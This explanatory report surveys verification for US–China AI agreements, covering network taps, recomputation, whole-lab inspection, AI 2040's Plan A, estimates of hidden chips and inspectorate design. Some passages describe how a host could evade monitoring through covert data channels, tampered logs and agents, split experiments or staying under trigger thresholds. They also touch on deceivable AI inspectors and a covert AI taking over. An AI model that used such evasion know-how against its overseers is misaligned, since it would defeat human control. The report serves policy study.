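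Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, could eventually replace the isolated clusters. One existing system needs about 13 minutes on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that, at that speed, 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. Each proof might take ten times as much computation for a model a hundred times larger. Researchers also still need a practical way to make the proofs reproduce the rounding of AI chips exactly.

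### What the design takes for granted

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), by the tap's designers Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, describes the device in more detail. It would also overwrite the parts of network messages where a host could hide information, using random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, though it would not directly prevent the work itself.

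That makes physical security essential. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to stop anyone from carrying out a drive, adding a cable or sending data by radio. Cankaya thinks defenders cannot realistically reduce hidden communication to zero but could keep it below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take about 250 years, while a page of text would take less than half a minute. The defences could therefore stop a host from removing a secretly trained model, but not necessarily from running one on site and sending out short answers.

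The host's secrets need stronger protection than this because the isolated clusters work directly on its models and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. A sabotaged cluster could leak one bit by disagreeing with the others at a chosen moment. Cankaya would limit how many such disagreements the two sides tolerate before they investigate.

The design is better suited to inference than to training. When a model answers users, the traffic at the edge of a small group of servers shows what those servers are doing. In a large training run, the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the cluster. Inspectors would have to isolate the whole cluster or tap its much faster internal connections, and engineers don't yet know whether they can tap those connections cheaply and at scale. This is a serious gap because MIRI's draft agreement mainly limits training, but the design could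 help with the inference controls that the draft leaves for later.

Repeating a computation shows what the chips did, but someone still has to decide whether the work was allowed. Checking a model against an approved list is straightforward, but deciding whether a conversation was part of a forbidden project takes judgement. With millions of checks a day, AI systems would have to make those decisions. Researchers have built early versions of such AI inspectors but do not know how well they would resist deliberate deception. The design also does not help to find undeclared data centres.

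### Prototypes in 2026

Most of the components exist. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that manufacturers already sell optical splitters in large numbers and that the German stock exchange uses network taps to monitor trading. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that demonstrating their gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

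Interest grew in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The firm's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares ways of calculating the hashes on ordinary and specialised processors.

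Lucid Computing, a start-up, is working with a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers, each with eight H100s, that will do real work during the tests. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. The first version of its system relies more on hardware security features than Cankaya's does. It checks the operator's list of jobs against measurements of power and network activity, without keeping the traffic itself.

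The institute will try to defeat the system. It sets its own test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad for Lucid. One target is to estimate the amount of computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. That may be accurate enough to detect a large undeclared project, but a small one could fall within the error. Lucid calls its system "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

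Amodo has graded the field's progress on the parts of a recomputation system. *Fides*, a paper on an open-source software version of a network tap, reports that Amodo rated four areas of work as active, seven as not on track, six as not started and one as uncertain. Lucid reports that the areas not on track include the security of the recomputation servers and ways to ensure technicians install taps correctly. Independent attempts to defeat recomputation had not started.

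No one has shown that a complete system can withstand an attack by a state. A government could buy the same equipment, practise on it in secret for years and use only the methods that worked. Few people are working on the defence. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people who found that the field was short of talent and money, and that mainland China had essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties. Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust a system that their own experts had not helped to test.

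### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, doubts that better technology will necessarily bring governments closer to a deal. One reason is that software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that seems harmless. A series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records, the reports might reveal when the next model is due. The host also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored data using future AI.

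Another reason is that no measurement can determine how much certainty is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a seismological finding. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

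Daley argues that these problems reinforce each other. A host that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and make the host more afraid of spying. More powerful analysis can make this worse and leave less room for agreement, because the host has to assume that its rival will learn more from whatever it reveals.

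To slow this cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that the evidence of compliance can be separated, both technically and institutionally, from the host's secrets. The host must also be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they should not have seen would not be enough. Daley also wants independent teams to test possible ways of cheating and publish their margins of error, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as a reason to reject the agreement.

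Amodo and Lucid argue that engineers can achieve this separation through "structured transparency". The two sides would agree on a few narrow claims, such as that certain chips only run finished models, and build a system that checks those claims and reveals nothing else. Cankaya's design largely meets Daley's demand, since the host sees every signal that leaves and the inspecting side never receives the records. Less precise instruments can also help. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that power sensors give only a rough picture of a data centre's activity, which is an advantage when the host is worried about leaks.

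Cankaya's system would leak some information even if it worked perfectly. The inspecting side would receive a hash for every batch of traffic, so it could probably tell how busy the site was by counting them. If the host also labelled the hashes to help inspectors choose samples, the labels would reveal what kinds of work it did. Daley expects rivals to combine this sort of harmless-looking data with other intelligence. But the leak would expose far less than a visit by inspectors who could examine the code, and a state might accept it in return for the same information about its rival.

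The disagreement is partly about domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman think domestic opponents can block arms control only because the trade-off between catching cheating and protecting secrets is usually so severe that no acceptable inspection would satisfy them. If so, a system that caught most cheating and revealed little would weaken the opposition. Daley, following the historian of nuclear verification Nancy Gallagher, expects some opponents to raise their demands however good the technology is. Some opponents did this in the test-ban negotiations, where they assumed the most favourable conditions for hiding a test and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. But the Cold War agreements that included inspections support Coe and Vaynman's view, because the superpowers accepted inspectors when they judged they had little to lose.

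Joint tests could narrow the dispute before negotiations begin. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process and proposes short, repeated exercises, which the two countries could at first run separately. These would need to measure how much secret information a verification system leaks as well as which violations it detects. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not in a complete system that a state is trying to exploit.

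## Inspectors inside a rival's laboratories: whole-lab inspection and AI 2040

Under Cankaya's system, a rival would learn little more than whether the host had passed a check. Under two proposals from summer 2026, it would learn far more. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August, would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the non-profit AI Futures Project released in July, would have the two countries inspect each other's data centres and publish their AI research.

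The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A uses a year-by-year story to recommend how governments could avoid that race. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the plan's aim as slowing superintelligence, since nobody can stop it, so that the world is ready when it comes.

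### What whole-lab inspectors would see

Under what AI Frontiers calls "whole-lab inspection", inspectors would walk through offices and data centres, question staff and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. They could see about as much as the company's head of information security.

The inspectors would need little new equipment. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments and the jobs researchers run. AI systems could search these records for possible violations, which inspectors would then follow up in person.

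This access could help enforce limits on autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. Chips doing such work may be running finished models, so an inspector who only counts chips would not notice it. Inspectors inside the company would first check whether the jobs that used the most compute were research into more capable models. They would also track how much compute the company used to run models for its own purposes. They could limit how long AI agents worked without supervision, and stop AI systems from starting training runs or approving the release of new models on their own.

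To enforce limits on post-training, inspectors would test a model before and after it. If the model had become much more capable or efficient, they could block its release or forbid the kind of training that caused the gain. They would also check the training data to see which abilities it was meant to improve, such as coding or medical diagnosis. The two governments could allow only some kinds of training, which might include training that makes a model harder to misuse, or narrow scientific work in fields such as medicine.

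Each of these checks has a weakness. Checking the largest jobs first works only if forbidden research needs large jobs, and Harack and colleagues expect a cheating laboratory to split its experiments into small ones. Testing a model before and after training depends on evaluations that MIRI says are falling behind the models. AI Frontiers would allow safety training that does not make a model much more capable, so the two governments would have to agree on how large a gain in capability to allow.

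A more basic problem is that the host keeps the records. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents to search its data, but a government that wanted to cheat could tamper with both the agents and the logs. Inspectors could bring AI systems they trusted, but these would still be reading the host's logs. Having people on site makes false logs harder to pass off, because the logs would have to match what the staff say and what the machines are doing. Whole-lab inspection therefore seems more likely to expose a company cheating alone than one with its government's help.

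A government could also move forbidden work from the companies to a classified laboratory. AI Frontiers would look for it using much the same sales records, satellite images and electricity data as MIRI's drafters, and would have the same difficulty with smaller sites.

AI Frontiers notes that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. That precedent shows that rivals will admit inspectors, but those inspectors had narrow tasks, and neither country let them read its officers' messages.

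### Have the secrets already leaked?

Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that states would refuse such broad access because it would expose too much. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies' secrets are already easy for states to steal. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs in company-wide chats. A state could also bribe or coerce insiders, hack the network or plant spyware in equipment before delivery. If a rival can already get the secrets, letting in its inspectors would do the host little additional harm.

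Some security staff seem to agree. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, recalls experts at major laboratories saying that the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated the labs and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". This account is second-hand, and China may have taken much less than the experts thought it could.

Testimony to a US commission on relations with China suggests that the difference matters. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) said that China's reasons to steal AI had been limited until recently but were growing. Anthropic had not let others test its Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. This implies that at least one important secret had not leaked by April 2026.

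Lohn also noted that AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities. An inspector who could read all their messages and code might find these and could pass them to hackers in the inspector's own country. To prevent this, a company would have to withhold some files from inspectors, and anyone cheating could then hide forbidden work among them.

The leak argument is also weaker for China. AI Frontiers' examples mostly concern American companies, including the risk that China will recruit its own nationals who work there. They offer little evidence of how much the United States already knows about Chinese laboratories, or of what Chinese leaders would lose by admitting American inspectors.

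Even if most secrets leak anyway, inspections would give a rival a more complete picture. A thief gets fragments and may not know what is missing, whereas an inspector could read the whole record of a project and ask its staff to explain it. Inspections might still be justified if both governments feared the race more than they feared helping a rival. But that argument depends on the danger of the race, and would hold even if the labs still had many secrets to lose.

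Inspectors could also spread dangerous methods by sharing what they learn. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed stationing Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another asked what would happen if a laboratory discovered a way to build superintelligence with very little compute. Both governments would learn the method, and either could use it in secret. The first reader hoped mainly to buy time, and conceded that such a discovery would be very bad news even if only two governments had it.

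### How Plan A would open up AI development

Under Plan A, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Chip makers would sell only to licensed customers, and both countries would send auditors to the factories.

The two governments would then locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help to trace the others. The project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario.

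Owners would move these chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", and each country's auditors could inspect the other country's sites. Auditors would check that monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. Alexander says engineers would need one to two years to get this equipment ready. The first set of hardware would cost less than $10 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

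The deal would start with a temporary halt to training. Companies would later resume under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, companies would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Each country would regulate its own companies but could check what the other country's companies were doing.

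The companies would also have to publish their research under a policy called "total research transparency". Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that, with few exceptions, the public could see whatever a company's own researchers could see, including training code and model designs. Anyone could also run the experiments that those researchers could run. Model weights and customer data would remain protected.

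| | Whole-lab inspection | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the research | The other country's inspectors | Everyone |
| Where inspectors do most of their work | AI companies | Chip factories and data centres |
| New technology needed at the start | None | Monitoring equipment that would take one to two years to develop |
| Main limits on AI | Autonomous research and post-training | A shared limit on capability, raised in steps |

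The *Planned Obsolescence* post comes from an evaluator at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and describes how little outsiders can see today. For a recent report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI, METR had to justify each question in advance. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove information before publication. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. One employee spent three weeks testing a company's systems from the inside and could not tell a manager how it was going.

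With open research, outsiders could find problems they did not know to ask about. Competitors' researchers would also have the expertise and the motive to report violations. But the same post warns that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. It predicts that governments will settle for a more limited system of outside audits.

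### What a hidden 1.5% could do

If governments found 98.5% of the world's chips, a state might still be hiding the remaining 1.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the missing share would be

0.015 × 20.2 million ≈ 303,000 chips.

If each chip equals one H100, that is 303,000 H100-equivalents. The real figure depends on the mix of chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

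10²⁶ ÷ (303,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 825,000 seconds,

or about nine and a half days. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that. A state that knew Anthropic's methods could therefore train a similar model in under two weeks, provided all the chips could work together.

The hidden chips would draw roughly 300 megawatts, at about 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents. A state could put them in three sites of 100,000 chips or thirty sites of 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers could not rule out well-hidden sites in that range. Spreading the work over many sites would make training slower and harder.

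The 98.5% estimate also assumes governments would do considerably better than outside researchers can. Koopmanschap and Barten expect public data to leave about 5% of chips without a known owner, and at the upper end of MIRI's estimate, smuggled chips in China alone would exceed the remaining 1.5%. Governments could demand sales records that researchers cannot see, but American inspectors would have to rely on Chinese companies for records of the chips China made before the deal.

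The AI Futures Project has also estimated how many chips China could divert if it began a year before the deal. The project estimates with 80% probability that, if both sides act competently, the share of the world's AI compute China could acquire without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation is between 0.1% and 1.4%. Readers quote this estimate in the discussion of the project's *Additional research for Plan A*.

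Their median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about five times the figure calculated above. The two estimates are consistent only if the world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins, around 2029 in the scenario. A covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days.

AI 2040 nevertheless expects a covert project to fail, because one training run would not be enough to reach superintelligence first. The project would have to keep improving its models, which takes a great deal of compute for experiments. The monitored data centres would have about 66 times as many chips as the hidden ones. If the monitored centres used half their compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, the hidden project would need more than two and a half years to match one month of their work. The gap would widen, because auditors at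 the factories would send every new chip to a monitored site.

According to Alexander, the AI 2040 team calculated that a project with the 1.5% of compute still hidden when the deal begins would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would have those years to find it. A member of the team notes that the estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents does not allow for the chance that investigators discover the project later.

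This argument depends on everyone else continuing to advance, which is why Plan A can tolerate far more hidden compute than MIRI's agreement can. One author says that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A, but might give it a large one if the rest of the world had stopped developing AI. A reader replied that Plan A also makes a successful covert project more dangerous, because a secret AI would have much more to take over in a world full of robots and data centres.

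The decade-long estimate also depends on slowing the improvement of algorithms. A covert project could read all the published research, so every better training method would make its few chips more useful. AI 2040 therefore proposes that regulators hold back new algorithms and that progress come mostly from adding compute, which a hidden project cannot copy. The extra compute is also a risk, because companies could quickly use it for forbidden research if the deal collapsed.

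If algorithms kept improving at the rate MIRI's drafters use, which cuts the compute required to a third each year, the hidden 1.5% of chips could in less than four years train anything the world's entire stock could train when the deal began. One reader doubted that regulators could do more than halve that pace. The reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its models slightly better. American regulators have only 200 staff and a long list of other complaints, and by the time they respond, companies in several countries have copied the method. At half the historical rate, the hidden chips would reach the same point in under eight years. That might not be enough for superintelligence, but it suggests that the estimate of more than a decade would be optimistic if regulators only halved the pace.

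The AI 2040 team acknowledges part of this problem. They had hoped that companies would invest less in new algorithms if they had to share them, but a critic objected that researchers like to publish and that openness might attract them. According to a comment in the same discussion, Romeo Dean, who led the project's work on verification and compute, found this compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The team also admits that they disagreed about covert projects while writing Plan A and remain very uncertain about them.

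### Trust in a "trustless" deal

Alexander describes Plan A as "trustless", meaning that each country would benefit even if it expected the other to cheat as hard as it could. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the two countries would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever judged the evidence and settled disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

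Better engineering, such as Cankaya's design, could solve some of these problems. But much of the technology is unfinished, and Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project itself rates core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The scenario allows about three years to get from prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

Other problems are political. Friedman argues that monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which might be unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as limited access to declared civilian data centres and shared tests for particular dangers.

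In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz collects similar objections and agrees that terms acceptable to both countries would be hard to find, but adds that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis made them attractive. Kokotajlo argues that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal. The leading country would still need its own reason to sign, such as fear of losing control of its AI.

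The same openness could also expose ordinary users. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Plan A would give governments physical access, in readable form, to most of what people ask AI systems. Some consumer computing would keep no records, but the guaranteed share would be tiny, and the critic sees nothing to stop governments from dropping the protection. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative the authors had considered except a full halt to AI development, and that Plan A could still work if much more of this computing kept no records.

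Kokotajlo has changed another part of the plan. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, recorded in August, he regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States and China reach a deal. Serious regulation at home would be easier to pass and would make an agreement with China more likely. AI Frontiers also suggests that the United States could slow its own companies first and then offer China a reciprocal audit. Inspectors would gain experience in American laboratories, but not with the hardest part of the job, which is inspecting a laboratory that a foreign government is helping to cheat.

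### Who decides what is forbidden

Plan A describes in detail how each country would monitor the other, but says much less about what would happen when they disagreed. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it safe. American regulators want to ban it, because a model that can gain new abilities after its safety tests makes those tests unreliable. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. In general, countries would ban a practice if a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered it unsafe.

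The critique on LessWrong objects that this is hardly an agreement. International agreements usually limit how countries settle disputes, as the World Trade Organization's procedures are meant to do for trade. Under Plan A, each country could cripple much of the other's AI industry if the deal failed, with no agreed procedure to follow first. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to sign on those terms. A vote might not help, since neither country would want to let others outvote it.

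Disputes about AI would also be harder to settle than disputes about missiles. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would have to judge whether a new training method was dangerous, and they often disagree. Even if inspectors reported exactly what a laboratory had done, the two governments might still argue about whether it mattered.

Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if somebody proposed one. He argued that even without one, open research and shared vulnerability would be a significant improvement on the present race. That is a reasonable case for trying Plan A, but it does not address the objection that governments might refuse to join. MIRI's draft is clearer on this point, because a training run that needs approval could go ahead only if both countries' inspectors agreed.

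Governments could also agree in advance on triggers for slowing AI down. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested choosing events that would make both sides more willing to do so, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic. People who expect no disaster could accept such a deal because they think the triggers will never occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the deal, since people have repeatedly ignored warning signs about AI that once seemed obvious reasons to stop.

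## Who the inspectors answer to

Governments will argue over inspectors' findings if either can dismiss the inspectors as biased, and calling them "independent" does not settle much. An American official inspecting a Chinese data centre owes nothing to the host but takes orders from Washington. An auditor who works for an AI company may have no ties to any government but still wants the company's next contract. Independence is easier to judge in parts that an outsider can check:

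- who appoints the inspectors, pays them and can dismiss them
- who chooses the sites, systems and records they examine
- who owns the data they collect
- who decides what to publish
- whether the host can reject individual inspectors

An arrangement can do well on some of these and badly on others. Who pays matters less if the payer controls nothing else. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that declares chemical weapons normally pays for inspections of their storage and destruction, but it does not choose the inspectors or write their reports.

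### National and institutional inspectors

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, students and young researchers spent two days searching it for lessons about AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, distinguishes three models among the database's 99 verification mechanisms. In the "party-on-party" model, states inspect each other. In the other two, a treaty either creates a new organisation to carry out inspections or delegates them to an existing one.

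Bilateral treaties almost always use the parties' own inspectors, while multilateral treaties do so about half the time. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 61 bilateral mechanisms, of which 58 (95%) use the parties' own inspectors and three use institutions. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, 53% use the parties' own inspectors, 26% use a body that the treaty created and 21% use an outside body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the 99 mechanisms come from 33 treaties and Chennery and colleagues say 31, but the difference does not affect the percentages, which count mechanisms.

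Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a strong precedent for using institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty. Their practical argument is convincing, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, or 18,528 pairs of states, and nobody could organise that many mutual inspections. The historical argument is weaker, because states also inspected each other in slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms. A treaty with many detailed provisions also counts several times in these figures.

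Institutions also rely on remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate seen when parties monitor each other. Bilateral treaties protect each side's own surveillance. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means appear in bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment.

For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a hybrid. A new international organisation would continuously monitor data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and any information that data-centre operators volunteered. Its inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked wrong or a member asked. The treaty would also forbid states from obstructing one another's satellites and other national means of monitoring, which would be new for a multilateral agreement.

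### Why a rival may prefer its own people

Bilateral treaties have also had the most demanding inspections. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. START I scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA verified, came next with 49. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 19. Wan and colleagues think the American and Soviet treaties did well because each side had as much reason and ability as the other to insist on rigorous checks.

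The bilateral treaties scored highest even though the score includes the independence of inspectors and theirs worked for one side. But Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves and gave extra weight to the number of mechanisms, which favours long, detailed treaties.

A government that fears cheating has good reasons to send its own inspectors. They have a strong incentive to look hard, and they report directly to the leaders who must decide how to respond, so the government does not have to wonder whether an international official has softened a finding to keep the peace. If inspections are reciprocal, each side also knows that abusing its access will invite the other to do the same. International inspectors are also not always neutral. In Iraq, the United States used the United Nations' inspectorate to gather intelligence for itself.

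The drawback of partisan inspectors is that other countries can dismiss their findings. If American inspectors accused China of a secret training run, Beijing could call the accusation a pretext, and a third country could not tell who was right. This matters most if enforcement depends on other states, for instance to join in sanctions.

Some AI proposals try to get the benefits of both. MIRI's draft agreement combines a central technical body with separate American and Chinese checks. Cankaya's design adds a third party's cluster to the two sides' own, so that neither side's equipment alone could produce a false accusation.

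### The nuclear and chemical inspectorates

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors. The head of each organisation appoints the staff, who may not take instructions from any government. Member states provide most of the funding for both. The United States and China would probably be the largest contributors to an AI inspectorate, so either could cripple it by withholding payment.

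Both organisations let the host object to individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the director general proposes an inspector, and the host has 30 days to say whether it accepts. The host can also object later, and the agency must then propose someone else. The director general takes the matter to the agency's Board of Governors only if repeated refusals hinder inspections.

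The chemical weapons rules are stricter. The OPCW sends each member a list of inspectors, and anyone the member does not reject in writing within 30 days counts as accepted. A member can withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team for that inspection.

An AI treaty would need at least this last protection. Few people could recognise a disguised training run from a cluster's logs, so a host that wanted to cheat could reject them one by one, giving a plausible excuse each time. The treaty could limit the number of rejections, but a host might then refuse to sign unless it could exclude people it suspected of being spies.

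The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years of service, while the IAEA can keep some experienced inspectors for longer. A limit makes it harder for an inspector to become too friendly with the people at a site, but it also means the organisation regularly loses its most experienced staff. An inspector who will soon need another job may also be reluctant to offend a possible employer.

Neither organisation relies only on its own observations. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares states' declarations, which it keeps confidential, with its own inspection results and other information, including public sources and what states volunteer about one another. Even a neutral inspectorate can thus depend on partisan sources for leads, and a state that supplies most of the tips will influence where inspectors look.

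An AI inspectorate could reduce this dependence by collecting leads itself. The IAEA's software gathers news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check and sort what it finds. Krawec considers a similar public database for AI highly feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Krawec considers compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware much less feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

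### Challenge inspections nobody requests

Treaties mostly entrust challenge inspections to institutions. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. These figures describe treaty provisions, some of which states have hardly used. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member formally requested a challenge inspection.

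The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it fairly easy to start a challenge inspection. After a member requests one, the accused state cannot veto it, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

Challenge inspections are difficult to use because a state has to make the accusation. It may have to reveal how it obtained its evidence, and the accused may retaliate or demand an inspection in return. If the accused has had time to remove the evidence, inspectors will find nothing and the accuser will look foolish or malicious. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states do not invoke challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power. With AI, the suspected violator might be a great power itself. MIRI's draft would make this worse by requiring both the United States and China to approve every challenge inspection.

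Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore add an automatic trigger. If monitoring showed an anomaly in a state's use of compute, such as a site drawing much more power than its declared work required, inspectors could go to the site without any government having to accuse another. Governments would do the difficult bargaining in advance, when they agreed how large an anomaly had to be to trigger an inspection, and being inspected would be less of an insult.

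There is little precedent for giving up this much control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take the idea of permanent monitoring partly from the comprehensive nuclear test ban, whose network has 337 facilities. But that treaty would allow an inspection only if a member requested it and at least 30 of the 51 states on the executive council voted for it.

A trigger's reliability would also depend on the accuracy of its measurements. Even with the 10% error that Lucid is aiming for, an estimate based on power use at a site the size of Colossus 2 could be wrong by 110,000 H100-equivalents. A trigger set below that margin would often send inspectors to compliant sites, while one set above it could miss a large secret project. A host that knew the threshold could stay just below it. A trigger that relied on sensors at declared sites would never go off at an undeclared one, so someone would still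 have to tip off the inspectors.

### Auditors for AI companies

AI companies already let some outsiders examine their models, though on terms the companies largely set. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments focus on overseeing laboratories while they prepare an international inspectorate. Domestic auditors could develop methods that international inspectors later use, but the auditors would first have to be independent of the companies.

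Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety and security claims. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because auditors can learn little from a well-behaved public model about a riskier one that the company uses internally. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how far others can rely on an audit.

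| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Safeguards for independence | What auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Also cooling-off periods and several sources of income | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Payment from a source other than the company; an oversight body that sees full reports | Collusion between several parties, or sabotaged monitoring equipment |
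| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Completely new ways to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable immediately and expected the second by the middle of the year. They thought that with large investments, the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year. They designed the fourth for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

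Independence requirements become stricter at higher levels, but at the first two the company can still pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms.

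The White House agreement of 29 September 2026 is much looser. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed it with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The agreement creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to "self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

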